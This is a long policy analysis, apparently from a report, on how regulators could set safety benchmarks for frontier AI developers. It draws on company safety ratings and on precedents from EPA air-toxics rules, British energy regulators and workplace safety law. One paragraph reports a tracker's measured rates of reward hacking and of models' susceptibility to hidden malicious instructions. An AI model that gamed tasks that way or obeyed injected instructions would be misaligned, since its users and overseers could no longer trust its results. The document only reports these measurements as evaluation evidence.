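Anthropic and OpenAI have similar totals but different scores in each dimension, so a change of leader would matter to a lagging developer. A developer with the median score in every dimension would need 29 more points on governance to match Anthropic, but only 15 to match OpenAI. On risk analysis, it would need 4 more to match Anthropic and 11 to match OpenAI.

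No other company in the study could come first under any weights, because each one trails either Anthropic or OpenAI in all four dimensions.

Anthropic's lead in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index is much more secure. Anthropic scores 2.66 and OpenAI 2.28, each an average of six domain scores. OpenAI leads only in risk assessment, by less than 0.4 points. If that lead were the full 0.4, Anthropic's average lead in the other five domains would be about 0.54. With those five weighted equally, OpenAI would then come first only if risk assessment carried more than 57% of the total weight.

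Anthropic also came first in the Future of Life Institute's summer and winter 2025 editions, scoring 2.64 to OpenAI's 2.10 in summer and 2.67 to 2.31 in winter. These results aren't fully independent, since most of the winter panel also graded the companies in 2026.

Lower positions are less stable. In winter 2025, xAI, Z.ai and Meta were within 0.07 points of each other. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that in the next edition Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI did not return the institute's survey for that edition, so some of its fall may reflect missing information. The whole-developer benchmark needs only the top place, but a regulator trying to identify the worst developers would have to account for these near-ties.

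### When a high score can offset a low one

Statisticians call a score built from many measures a composite indicator. The term covers any such score, including a single developer's total, so it means something different from the composite benchmark. The OECD and the European Commission's research centre published a handbook on these scores in 2008, and much of it concerns how far strength on one measure should make up for weakness on another.

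In a weighted average, a high score on one measure can fully offset a low score on another, and the weights determine how many points that takes. With equal weights, scores of 90 and 10 average 50, the same as two scores of 50. A company can therefore make up for a ten-point loss on risk treatment with a ten-point gain on governance, even if better governance would not prevent the same harm.

A geometric average, which multiplies the scores and then takes a root, reduces how much a high score can make up for a low one. Scores of 90 and 10 average to 30, the square root of 900, while two scores of 50 still average to 50. The United Nations switched its Human Development Index to a geometric average in 2010, partly so that high income could no longer fully make up for poor health or schooling.

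Some methods allow no offsetting. A rater can use only a company's lowest score, or compare two companies one criterion at a time and count how often each is ahead, ignoring the size of the lead. With the published scores, the winner depends on the method.

| Method | Anthropic | OpenAI | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average, equal weights | 34.25 | 33.25 | Anthropic |
| Ordinary average, governance 10%, others 30% each | 31.3 | 32.9 | OpenAI |
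| Ordinary average, governance 40%, others 20% each | 37.2 | 33.6 | Anthropic |
| Geometric average of the four dimensions | 32.4 | 33.0 | OpenAI |
| Lowest dimension | 21 | 28 | OpenAI |
| Criteria won head to head, out of 65 | 20 | 17 | Anthropic |

The companies tie on the other 28 criteria. OpenAI does better under the methods that punish weakness because its scores are more even.

In a safety rating, it makes sense to let a strong measure partly offset a weak one when both block the same route to harm, but an ordinary average is too forgiving because it also lets strong protection on one route offset weak protection on another. A geometric average isn't an easy replacement, because a single zero makes the whole result zero, and every company in the SaferAI study scored zero on at least three criteria. It can only work on broader groups of criteria, or with a minimum score in place of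 zero.

Raters usually test a ranking by varying the weights, averaging the scores in other reasonable ways, leaving out one criterion at a time, and recording how often each company comes first. Anthropic leads under about 57% of the possible weightings of SaferAI's four dimensions, if all weightings are equally likely, and OpenAI leads under the rest. That is a poor basis for making competitors adopt all of one company's practices. A regulator might reasonably ask for 90% or more before calling any developer the best.

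Outsiders can run such tests only if the rater publishes the individual scores. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence scored companies on 42 recommended practices and published the scores in an open spreadsheet, where readers can change them and see how the totals change. It found that no company met more than 82% of the practices. The highest total in the SaferAI study is 34%, largely because SaferAI used a more demanding list. A rule that required a fixed percentage would therefore need to specify which list it used.

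### Ratings that disagree

Raters also disagree about the order of the companies. Stelling and colleagues put Meta (21%) just above Google DeepMind (20%). They note that AI Lab Watch, a scorecard run by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The Future of Life Institute also ranks Google DeepMind well above Meta.

The raters disagree mostly because they rate different things. Meta's framework describes how its models could lead to catastrophe and how the company will watch for new risks after release, while Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases like "may be updated if deemed necessary". SaferAI now counts only such commitments, though its first edition also assessed companies' efforts to find flaws in their models, as TIME reported in 2024. The other two raters also give credit for safety research and for reports on individual models, where Google DeepMind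 does better.

Google DeepMind is ahead of both Anthropic and OpenAI in one AI Lab Watch category, planning for the possibility that dangerous capabilities appear soon. In July 2025, Stein-Perlman (2025) gave Google DeepMind 26%, Anthropic 14% and OpenAI zero. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he wrote of the site's scores that he didn't "feel great about the numbers", though he thought they were much better than nothing. He saw the site mainly as a collection of information.

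A different developer, IBM, leads on disclosure. It scores 95 points on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, while Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are in the middle of the table, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). A regulator has to decide what "best" means before using a rating to identify the best developer.

Ratings that agree aren't always independent evidence. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and underlying evidence for its safety frameworks domain, though its own experts did the grading. It also used AI Lab Watch's record of published safety research. A mistake in either source could therefore affect two ratings.

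The institute's index doesn't assess how well companies protect their model weights from theft, which is an important area, because companies rarely disclose enough about it. The top-ranked company is therefore the best overall only when weight security is left out.

Tests of the models themselves avoid some of these problems. In December 2026, the AI safety startup Gray Swan launched a tracker with 17 benchmarks, described in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. One of them measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this least, at 0.8%, compared with 4.1% for two of Anthropic's models. Google's Gemini 4 Argon best resisted malicious instructions hidden in the material it was processing, with Anthropic's models close behind. Attackers succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon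 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts.

These results are better evidence of divided leadership than the scores for written policies, since Gray Swan measured what the models did. They also show that a developer's products can differ greatly. Google's smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash had a reward hacking rate of 62.8%, among the highest reported, so a benchmark based on Google's practice would have to specify the model. The tracker doesn't measure weight security or outside evaluation, so it can't show who is best overall.

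### Lucky scores

A benchmark built from the highest scores tends to include raters' overly generous errors. Suppose ten developers are equally safe, with a true score of 50 in each of five equally weighted areas. The raters' errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 10, so about two-thirds of the scores are within 10 points of the truth.

The largest of ten such errors averages 1.54 standard deviations above zero. The top score in each area therefore averages 50 + 1.54 × 10 = 65.4. The composite consists of five of these top scores, so it also averages 65.4.

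A developer's overall score is more accurate than its score in a single area, because the errors in the five area scores partly cancel out. The overall score has a standard deviation of 10/√5, or 4.47, so the best overall score among the ten developers averages 50 + 1.54 × 4.47 = 56.9.

Every developer's true score is 50, so both benchmarks are too high, the composite by 15.4 points and the best overall score by 6.9. A regulator would see an 8.5-point gap between them and might conclude that the developers had a lot to learn from each other, even though they are identical. The chance that one of the ten developers would have the top score in all five areas, and so meet the composite, is one in 10,000.

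The size of the problem depends on the number of areas, the number of raters and the kind of errors they make.

| Change to the example | Composite | Best overall score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4 | 56.9 |
| 65 areas instead of five | 65.4 | 51.9 |
| Half of the error variance is shared across a developer's areas | 65.4 | 61.9 |
| Four independent raters, with their scores averaged | 57.7 | 53.4 |

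The shared errors in the third row could come from a rater who admires a company and scores it generously in every area. Averaging across areas doesn't cancel these errors, so the whole-developer benchmark loses much of its advantage.

Lucky scores matter less when companies really differ. If one developer truly deserved 80 in an area and the other nine deserved 50, the top score would average less than a point above 80. The composite is therefore more reliable where one company is far ahead than where several are close together.

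Errors that barely change a developer's total can also change which developer ranks first. SaferAI scores in steps, and Stelling and colleagues admit that the boundary between 25% and 50% isn't always sharp. Anthropic received 50% for covering the main known risks, a criterion that carries 5% of the total weight. Changing this one debatable score, out of 780, to 25% would have lowered Anthropic's total by 1.25 points, enough to put OpenAI first and make it the whole-developer benchmark.

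More raters would help, as the table shows. Alaga and colleagues also suggest a Delphi study, in which experts grade the frameworks, discuss their reasons at a workshop and then revise their grades. The discussion can correct misreadings, but it may also lead experts to share the same mistake.

Another remedy is to have one panel pick the leader in each area and use a separate panel's scores for those leaders as the standard. A company that was lucky with the first panel is no more likely than any other to be lucky with the second. In the example, the composite would average 50, the correct value. The same method works for the best developer overall. It fails if both panels make the same mistake, as they might if both relied on a company's own description of its safeguards.

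### Promises and practice

SaferAI scores what a company's written policy promises, whether or not the company keeps those promises. xAI shares the top score of 75% for telling the public about its risks with Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. xAI had promised in its framework to share test results, but in July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a model card, a document that describes a model and the results of its tests. An earlier draft of the framework also set specific limits on dangerous capabilities. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's limits in cyber tests, and xAI left them out of the final version, published in August.

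This case wouldn't change the composite, because three other companies have the same score. A lead held by only one company is riskier, especially if that company is outside the frontier five. Companies outside the five scored highest on 16 criteria, and on some of these a single company leads. Cohere, for example, has the lowest total of the twelve companies, 8%, but the highest score for giving priority to the most severe and likely risks. Its score would become the composite's standard for every frontier developer on that criterion.

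Such companies may find it easier to write ambitious documents, especially when a promise takes effect only after a model becomes dangerous. G42 scored 90% for stating how secure its models should be at each level of capability, ahead of Google DeepMind and Meta at 75%. Its framework says that even state-backed attackers should be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. No frontier developer is known to have security that good. G42 can promise it without spending much until it builds a model that needs it, while a company that already has such a model would have to start spending immediately.

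G42 also leads on outside audits, scoring 90% for promising a yearly check that it follows its framework. Anthropic scored 75% for promising a review about once a year and stating that the reviewers would look at procedure, not results. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, so someone else should check G42's score. The scores also don't reflect how good the auditors are, so a company could get full credit for hiring a firm that lacked the expertise to notice a serious problem.

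Written policies can also make a company look worse than it is. Anthropic described its open-ended search for harmful model behaviour in a 2022 research paper, but scored zero for looking for unknown risks because its framework doesn't promise to do so. Google DeepMind lost credit when a new version of its framework replaced the names of three internal safety councils with "appropriate governance function", though the councils may have kept working as before. The composite could therefore be too low in some areas and too high in others, and we can't tell which from the written policies.

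Broader ratings have a similar problem. The Future of Life Institute looks at conduct as well as policies, but it can't verify what companies say about themselves, so it has to assume their official reports are true.

### Filtering out empty leads

The objection about paper promises is best answered by counting a practice only after a company has used it and an outsider has checked. Alaga and colleagues warn of "safety washing", in which companies make their frameworks sound better than they are. They propose audits as one way to grade frameworks, with auditors given access to confidential information and key staff. One of their criteria is how likely the company is to keep its commitments.

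A regulator could apply this test to either benchmark. For a risk committee, the auditor could ask for records of a decision about a real model, preferably one where the committee delayed a release or demanded changes. For weight security, the auditor could hire skilled attackers. For G42's yearly audits, it could ask for the reports. If a leading practice failed the test, the lead would go to the company with the next-best practice that passed. For audits, that might be Anthropic, and the standard would fall from 90% to 75%. If G42's risk committee did not actually operate, the standard there would fall to Meta's 25%.

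Checking the composite may take no more work than checking the whole-developer benchmark. For the composite, an auditor would start with the leading practice on each of the 62 criteria where some company scored above zero, and would check other practices only if the leading one didn't hold up. For the whole-developer benchmark, the auditor would have to check all of Anthropic's and OpenAI's practices, because their totals are so close. But the composite requires more companies to cooperate, including some the regulator might have no power over.

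If a standard required demonstrated use, a new safeguard wouldn't count until a company had run it for some time, perhaps through one full model release, so the standard would lag behind the best ideas. Companies might also publish less ambitious plans if promises alone earned no credit. A regulator could reduce both problems by listing promising but unproven practices separately and reviewing them each year.

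An auditor should record the conditions under which the company used a practice, including how capable the model was, how many users it had and how strong the attackers were. Outside auditors can be wrong, or too close to the company that pays them, so the regulator could choose the auditors itself and send a second team to recheck a sample of the leading practices.

Audits would add the most information about weight security, where outsiders now know the least. A company could show its defences to a cleared auditor, who would publish only a score and the kind of attacker the defences had stopped. A regulator could then consider the risk of weight theft when deciding who is best overall, and the composite's security standard could be based on tested defences instead of the length of Amazon's documentation.

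## How have regulators of energy, air pollution and workplace safety answered the same question?

Regulators in other industries have answered this question in different ways. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) bases its limits on toxic air pollution on the cleanest plants for each pollutant, even if no plant meets all the limits at once. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) compared energy suppliers by total cost, partly to avoid a benchmark that none of them had achieved. Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, now combines the two methods. British workplace safety law is harder to classify, but it seems to address one risk at a time and lets firms weigh the cost of each measure.

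### Toxic air pollution in the United States

From 1970 to 1990, the Clean Air Act required EPA to limit each toxic pollutant according to its risk to human health. EPA listed only eight pollutants in that time and set limits for seven, partly because scientists weren't sure which substances were dangerous. In 1990 Congress abandoned this approach, listed nearly 200 pollutants itself and told EPA to base the limits on what the cleanest plants were already achieving, according to the history in the D.C. Circuit's *United States Sugar Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2016). The D.C. Circuit is the federal appeals court that hears most challenges to EPA's national rules.

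EPA first groups similar plants. It divides industrial boilers by their main fuel, for example, so that it doesn't compare a coal boiler with a gas one. It then sets a minimum standard for each group, called the floor. A new plant must do at least as well as the best controlled similar plant. An existing plant must match the average of the best 12% in its group, or of the best five if the group has fewer than 30 plants. EPA can't consider cost when it sets the floor, but it must do so when it decides whether to set a stricter standard.

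The dispute arose because the plant that best controls one pollutant is often not the best at controlling another. When EPA wrote its rules for large industrial boilers in 2011, it found that some were among the best in their group at controlling one pollutant and among the worst at controlling another. It therefore used different boilers to set the limits for soot and other particles, hydrogen chloride, mercury and carbon monoxide. In at least two groups, no boiler had met all the limits. A companion rule covered 28 small incinerators in remote places, of which two met all the limits for existing units and none met all the limits for new ones.

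Industry groups argued that the Act didn't allow this. The Act refers to the "best controlled similar source", which they took to mean one real plant, and they said EPA had invented a "hypothetical composite" instead. They argued for the equivalent of a whole-developer benchmark, in which EPA would find the best incinerator overall and use its emissions for every limit, even if a second incinerator emitted less carbon monoxide and a third emitted fewer particles.

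EPA had already answered the argument for whole-plant standards when it issued its boiler rule, *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants for Major Sources* (2011). If the boilers that best controlled metals were also the worst at controlling organic compounds, a whole-plant standard would have to be weak on one or the other. The worst plant for a particular pollutant could even count as one of the best overall. EPA called the likely result a "least common denominator" standard.

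To find the best plant overall, EPA would also have had to decide which pollutants mattered most. Some companies suggested weighting the pollutants by toxicity. EPA refused because this would bring back the risk judgements that Congress had removed from this stage in 1990. The companies also pointed out that EPA could tighten a weak floor later. EPA replied that it would then have to justify the extra cost, so some weak limits would probably stay weak.

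EPA did accept that if controlling metals made a boiler worse at controlling organic compounds, it would have to take the conflict into account when it set the limits. But nobody had given it data showing such a conflict, and it said that a number of existing boilers already met all the limits for existing boilers. It also cited an earlier case in which an appeals court had upheld limits that were each met by at least one plant, even though no plant met all of them.

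The D.C. Circuit ruled for EPA in 2016. The judges found that the Act doesn't specify how to decide which plant is best, so its wording allowed either side's method. They thought EPA's method was reasonable because the floor is meant to reduce emissions of each listed pollutant.

The judges also considered how EPA could have chosen the best plant overall, and saw problems with both methods they could think of. EPA could add up each plant's emissions and choose the plant with the lowest total. The limits would then be strict for some pollutants and lenient for others, depending on that plant's strengths. Alternatively, EPA could give more weight to the most dangerous pollutants, but Congress had given it no guidance on how to rank them.

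The industry groups relied on a speech in which Senator Durenberger said that EPA should choose the technology with the greatest overall benefit when two technologies couldn't work together. The court accepted this for truly incompatible technologies, but the industry groups hadn't identified any. It held that the limits weren't unlawful "merely because few or no units have achieved those standards for all pollutants".

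One objection resembles the problem of lucky scores in AI ratings. Small incinerators burn waste in batches, and the companies argued that some units had the best results because they were burning cleaner waste on the day of the test. Limits drawn from several lucky units would together be harder to meet than any real unit's performance suggested. The court rejected the argument, partly because the companies hadn't shown that their incinerators couldn't feasibly meet the limits.

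EPA sets its limits somewhat above the average emissions that the best plants recorded, because a typical test consists of three short measurements and can't capture how much a plant's emissions vary over a year. EPA estimates that variation with a statistical method. A regulator could similarly set each AI safety standard a little below the top score, with a bigger margin where the raters are less certain.

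EPA estimated that even a later, less stringent version of the boiler rule would affect about 14,000 existing boilers and process heaters. It put the cost to their owners at $4.6 billion for equipment, or $1.2 billion a year including running costs, the Congressional Research Service reports in *EPA’s Boiler MACT*.

### Would the 2016 ruling come out the same way today?

The 2016 ruling relied on *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision that required judges to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in June 2024.

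The effect was clear by September 2024, when the D.C. Circuit decided *United States Sugar Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), a case about when a boiler counts as new. U.S. Sugar had finished a $65 million boiler in 2019, and EPA wanted it to meet the limits for new boilers that the agency had first proposed in 2020. Each side admitted that the other's reading of the Act was plausible. Under the old approach, U.S. Sugar's admission would have helped EPA considerably. The court instead looked for the best reading and decided that U.S. Sugar's was better.

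If the dispute over separate limits for each pollutant first arose today, the court would have to decide whether EPA's reading was the best one. EPA would have a good chance of winning, because the judges didn't rely on deference when they criticized the two ways to choose a best plant or when they said the floor is meant to reduce each pollutant. But they also found that the industry's reading fits the words of the Act, so EPA could lose.

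The ruling is still precedent, because the Supreme Court said in *Loper Bright* that it was not calling earlier decisions of this kind into question. In *Sierra Club v. Environmental Protection Agency*, Judge Pillard (2018) also described the floor as a limit that EPA must set "with respect to each pollutant", though her case concerned other issues. A legislature that wanted a composite for AI could avoid this argument by writing "the best practice in each area" into the law and listing the areas.

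### The costs of British energy suppliers

The CMA faced a similar choice in 2016, when it investigated whether households were paying too much for gas and electricity. Its *Appendix 9.11* (2016) compared the six largest suppliers' indirect costs, which include metering, marketing, customer service, central services and unpaid bills, to find out how much of the price came from inefficiency.

The CMA had figures for each category but based its benchmark on the total, for two reasons. The suppliers divided up their costs differently, so a firm might look efficient in one category only because it had recorded the expense in another. Higher spending in one category can also reduce costs elsewhere. If the CMA had added together the lowest cost in each category, it might have found suppliers inefficient against a total that none of them could achieve.

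For example, one supplier might spend £30 per customer on service and lose £10 to unpaid bills, while another spends £15 on service and loses £25. Both have total costs of £40 per customer. Taking the lower figure in each category gives a total of £25, but that may be impossible to achieve if the first supplier loses less because its larger staff helps customers who fall behind with their payments.

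The CMA at first made a similar mistake by calculating a separate benchmark for each year. It used the lower quartile, a cost level that roughly the cheapest quarter of firms meet. The suppliers objected that costs vary from year to year. A firm that postpones a project, for example, looks cheap one year and expensive the next, so a benchmark built from each year's cheapest results could be lower than any firm's costs over the whole period. The CMA agreed and switched to the lower quartile for 2007 to 2014 as a whole.

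It then had to decide how demanding the benchmark should be, which made a large difference to the result.

| Benchmark for 2007 to 2014 | Estimated excess cost | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile, with savings by the two cheapest firms subtracted | £2.3 billion | £290 million |
| Lower quartile, counting only the firms above it | £3.3 billion | £420 million |
| The cheapest firm, SSE | £6.8 billion | £850 million |

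The CMA thought it might be reasonable to compare every firm with SSE, since they all sold the same product in much the same way. But it chose the lower quartile as its main benchmark because the firms' customers differed. Customers with prepayment meters cost £63 more each to serve than those who paid by direct debit, and customers who paid on receiving a bill cost £100 more.

Several suppliers thought even this was too harsh. E.ON's advisers argued that low costs could reflect poor service. For example, they said, E.ON read its customers' meters twice a year, while SSE read them once every two years. They also noted that the supplier with the lowest indirect costs had the highest direct costs, which suggested it might have put some expenses in a different part of its accounts. The CMA replied that suppliers had little room to do this and that their services didn't differ enough to explain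 the gaps in costs.

The objection about meters applies to AI safety ratings too, because a total may not show what a company gave up to achieve it. The CMA's benchmark was also looser than the whole-developer benchmark. It didn't copy SSE's or any other firm's spending in each category, so a supplier could match it with any mixture of costs.

The CMA used its benchmark to estimate how much customers had lost, and did not order any supplier to meet it. An error in the benchmark therefore had milder consequences than one in a mandatory safety standard would have.

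### Electricity networks and the mixed approach

Ofgem's benchmarks have more direct consequences. The companies that own local electricity networks are monopolies, so Ofgem limits what they can collect from customers, and it bases the limit partly on what an efficient company would spend. Customers overpay if the limit is too high, but an efficient company may be unable to cover its costs if the limit is too low.

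Ofgem used four statistical models to estimate efficient costs for 2023 to 2028 (Pollitt, 2026, *The role of benchmarking in incentive regulation*). Three compared whole companies, and each had a weight of one-sixth. The fourth compared costs activity by activity and had a weight of one-half. If each whole-company model gave an efficient cost of £100 million and the activity model gave £90 million, the combined estimate would be £95 million.

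Ofgem also sets its efficiency target below the level of the most efficient company. Companies have until the third year to reach the 85th percentile, roughly the level of the third best of the 14 networks. Pollitt sees the large weight on the activity model as a sign that whole-company comparisons matter less than they used to.

The mixture has caused at least one legal problem. Ofgem sets a total allowance for each company and divides it among categories, so that it can monitor spending and adjust the allowance if, for instance, the switch to low-carbon energy happens faster than expected. Northern Powergrid, which runs two networks in the north of England, appealed against the way Ofgem had divided its allowance. Ofgem had rejected the company's high forecast of the spending needed to meet growing demand, but still used the proportions from that forecast to help divide the smaller total.

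The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which hears such appeals, ruled in the company's favour on this point in *Northern Powergrid (Northeast) Plc and Northern Powergrid (Yorkshire) Plc* (2023). It found that Ofgem had acted irrationally by relying on proportions from a forecast that Ofgem itself had rejected. The CMA did not object in principle to blending proportions from different sources, and it did not rule on whether half was the right weight for the activity model.

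A composite for AI could go wrong in the same way if its parts rest on different assumptions. A developer that offers a model only to invited users might need less monitoring than one that offers it to everyone. A regulator that combined the first developer's monitoring with the second's open access would separate each practice from the conditions that made it adequate.

A Dutch case shows how much depends on the way a regulator applies a benchmark. In 2000, the Dutch energy regulator compared 19 electricity companies and gave most of them three years to remove all the inefficiency it had measured. This led to about 300 court cases, and the competition authority overturned the decisions. Pollitt blames the rushed timetable and the regulator's failure to explain its method. The Netherlands later adopted a benchmark based on average costs across the industry.

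Germany's more cautious regulator calculated four efficiency scores for each company and used the highest, with a minimum of 60%. Courts and appeal bodies can't always settle which method is right. When Mid Kent Water challenged the statistics behind its price limit, Britain's Competition Commission concluded in 2000 that it was difficult to choose between the models.

The Dutch and German regulators both used data envelopment analysis, which compares each company with the real companies, or mixtures of them, that produce the most for what they spend. With this method, measuring more things makes companies look better, because a company that is unusual in some respect has fewer others to be compared with. Adding criteria to a composite benchmark tends to do the opposite, widening the gap between the benchmark and any real company. Whether more detailed AI ratings would help or hurt a lagging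 developer would therefore depend on which kind of benchmark the regulator used.

### Good practice in British workplaces

The evidence from workplace safety is less direct, because the law sets a general duty to do what is reasonably practicable rather than a standard based on ranking firms. That duty covers nuclear sites as well as ordinary workplaces, and inspectors from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) start from relevant good practice.

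HSE recognises good practice for particular kinds of case, which suggests a separate comparison for each hazard. A chemical works could use one standard for storing flammable liquids and another for preventing falls, without having to identify the safest chemical works in the country and copy everything it does. On this reading, a firm's excellent fire precautions would not count in its favour when an inspector assesses its ladders.

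This resembles a composite but sets a lower target in each area, because recognised good practice is usually less demanding than the best any employer does. Well-established practices are also more likely than record performances to work together, because many firms will have used several established practices at once.

A firm may replace one safety measure with another that is at least as safe against the same hazard. The duty also covers all the risks to workers together. For example, sealing a room might contain a toxic gas but trap the people inside, and an employer could hardly justify the seal by citing only the gas. Firms therefore have a reason to assess the whole plant after they have dealt with each hazard.

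### Why the answers differ

The wording of the law explains part of the difference. Congress told EPA to reduce each pollutant and kept cost out of the minimum standard. The British duty to do what is reasonably practicable brings cost into every decision. The CMA had more freedom in 2016, because it was choosing a way to measure inefficiency and no statute specified which firms were best.

The subject of a rule matters more than its wording, though. Regulators have used totals where the parts can replace each other and separate standards where they can't. Money saved on marketing is worth as much as money saved on metering, so it makes sense to add the two together. But reducing mercury doesn't undo the harm from hydrogen chloride, and a good fire alarm doesn't prevent falls from ladders.

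They also had to consider who would pay for a mistake.

| Regulator | Basis of the standard | If the standard is too weak | If the standard is too strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPA | Best performance on each pollutant | People breathe more toxic pollution | Plant owners pay for expensive equipment |
| CMA, 2016 | Total indirect cost, lower quartile | The CMA underestimates what customers lost | The CMA overestimates what customers lost |
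| Ofgem, 2023 to 2028 | Half whole-company models, half activity model | Customers pay too much | Efficient companies can't cover their costs |
| HSE | Recognised good practice, then further reasonable measures | Workers and neighbours get hurt | Firms pay for measures that add little safety |

In the two safety cases, a standard that is too weak hurts people who have no say in how the plant is run, while one that is too strict mostly costs the owner money. In the energy cases, both mistakes are mainly financial, and a network company that can't cover its costs may give its customers worse service. This helps explain why energy regulators have been more willing to accept less than the best performance.

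### How frontier AI compares

Frontier AI is more like air pollution than energy costs, at least when a benchmark covers separate routes to harm, such as theft and misuse. The energy cases are a closer match for safeguards, such as classifiers and account monitoring, that block the same route.

An AI regulator would also struggle, as EPA did, to decide who is best overall, since Anthropic's narrow lead in SaferAI's ratings depends on how the scores are weighted. Congress avoided this kind of problem for air pollution by requiring limits that didn't depend on ranking the pollutants.

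If a standard for frontier AI is too weak and a catastrophe follows, most of the people harmed will have had nothing to do with the developer. The German practice of giving each company its most favourable score makes sense for electricity networks, where the main danger is taking away money the company needs. For AI safeguards, the same practice would shift risk from the developer to the public.

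EPA, however, had better evidence than an AI regulator would have that its limits could be met together. Some boilers met every limit for existing units, and engineers had no reason to think the controls would interfere with one another. No AI developer has yet tried to run all the leading safeguards at once. An AI regulator could still follow EPA in requiring a company that claims two requirements conflict to produce the supporting data. Developers are in the best position to provide it because they know far more than outsiders about how their own safeguards interact.

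Air regulators also have many more plants to compare. Under the American rule for small groups of plants, the standard for existing plants is the average of the best five. If regulators applied that rule to the five leading AI developers, the standard would be the industry average, including the laggards. The invented developers Alder, Birch and Cedar, and the lagging Dogwood, illustrate this.

| | Weight security | Misuse classifiers | Outside evaluation | Points Dogwood must gain |
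|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogwood's current scores | 55 | 30 | 50 | |
| Composite of the best scores (rule for new plants) | 90 | 85 | 80 | 120 |
| Alder's scores (whole-developer benchmark) | 90 | 60 | 45 | 65 |
| Average of all four (rule for existing plants) | 58.75 | 55 | 55 | 33.75 |

A standard set at the average would be much easier for Dogwood to meet than one set at Alder's scores. Yet none of the four developers fully meets the average, because Alder falls short on outside evaluation and the other three fall short on security. Even a fairly lenient standard can therefore go unmet, so the objection that no company has met the whole set doesn't, by itself, show that a standard is too demanding.

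A bigger difference is that EPA can test the gas in a chimney and express the result in parts per million, while much of the evidence on AI developers consists of scores for written policies. American courts let EPA limit one substance as a stand-in for another only if reducing the first reliably reduces the second. In 2018, Judge Pillard ruled that EPA had not justified loosening some of its limits on carbon monoxide, which it used as a stand-in for a group of organic pollutants. By this test, a written promise to protect model weights would be a poor stand-in for actual protection, because a company can strengthen the promise without making the weights any safer.

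When EPA can't feasibly measure emissions, the Clean Air Act lets it require a particular practice, such as a regular tune-up, instead of a numerical limit. An AI regulator could likewise require specific measures to protect model weights, such as limits on how fast data can leave sensitive machines, until auditors can reliably score how secure the weights are.

The American distinction between new and existing plants could be useful too. Existing plants get up to three years to comply with stricter limits, while new ones generally have to comply at once, because designing the equipment in from the start is cheaper than adding it later. A developer planning a data centre could likewise build in leading protection against theft more cheaply than one refitting an old site. But AI safeguards can improve greatly within months, so a standard with a three-year deadline could be badly out of date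 before existing developers had to meet it.

EPA's limits have gone out of date slowly by comparison. When EPA revised 34 of its boiler standards in 2022, it chose to use the data behind its 2013 standards so that similar boilers would face similar rules, and the D.C. Circuit allowed this. A frontier AI benchmark based on nine-year-old practice would leave out almost all the safeguards that now protect frontier models.

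The Clean Air Act lets EPA set easier standards for plants that emit less, and EPA can consider what small businesses can afford. These allowances work because a small plant usually does less damage. A small AI developer with a very capable model could cause as much harm as a large one, so its size would be a much better reason to give it technical help than to let it protect the model less well.

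## What do current AI rules and company policies compare developers with?

None of the main AI rules in Europe and the United States uses the best developer overall as its standard. The European Union's code of practice sets requirements area by area, and some go beyond anything developers already do. American laws mostly hold each developer to its own promises. Company policies refer to competitors, but usually as a reason to accept weaker safeguards.

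### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm that only the most advanced models could cause. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Act allows fines for breaching them from August 2026. Companies can sign a voluntary code of practice to help show that they comply, but those that don't sign must meet the same duties in another way. The European Commission describes the code's safety chapter as relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

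The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two levels of good practice. "Best practice" means the methods that companies with such models accept as those that "best assess and mitigate systemic risks" at the time. "State of the art" means "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice".

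Both definitions concern methods rather than companies. As with a composite benchmark, a regulator applying the code could therefore take the state of the art in testing from one developer and in risk modelling from another, without deciding which developer is better overall.

The state of the art can be stricter than a composite, because it includes research that no developer has adopted. For example, no company in SaferAI's study scored above 10% for promising to look for unknown kinds of risk, so a composite would require very little. But Stelling and colleagues point out that researchers have published methods for looking for such risks. The code requires "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations, including open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour.

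A best-practice standard can be weaker than a composite. If only one company uses an excellent safeguard, its competitors may not have accepted it as best practice, and those with weaker safeguards have a reason not to. British workplace safety law avoids this problem by having the regulator decide which practices qualify.

The outcome also depends on how many companies have a say. The experts who led the drafting assumed the chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the drafters cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed that threshold within a few years. If the Commission doesn't raise the threshold, "best practice" could come to mean whatever a large, mixed group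 of companies accepts.

The code doesn't require the state of the art everywhere.

| Area | What the code requires |
|---|---|
| Safety framework | State of the art |
| Model evaluations, risk modelling and risk estimates | At least the state of the art |
| Tests of whether safeguards work | At least state-of-the-art techniques |
| Safeguards against misuse, such as classifiers | "Appropriate" measures that hold up well enough under attack |
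| Weight security | Protection against specified kinds of attacker, with a list of measures |
| Outside evaluation | Qualified, independent evaluators with adequate access, with some exceptions |

The strictest language applies mainly to finding and measuring risk. A developer must use leading methods to test its classifiers, but the classifiers themselves need only be appropriate. But under the code's introductory principles, appropriate measures will "often" mean at least the state of the art, unless the developer can conclusively rule out systemic risk with less advanced measures. A lagging developer with mediocre classifiers would therefore have to justify them, though it wouldn't automatically be in breach.

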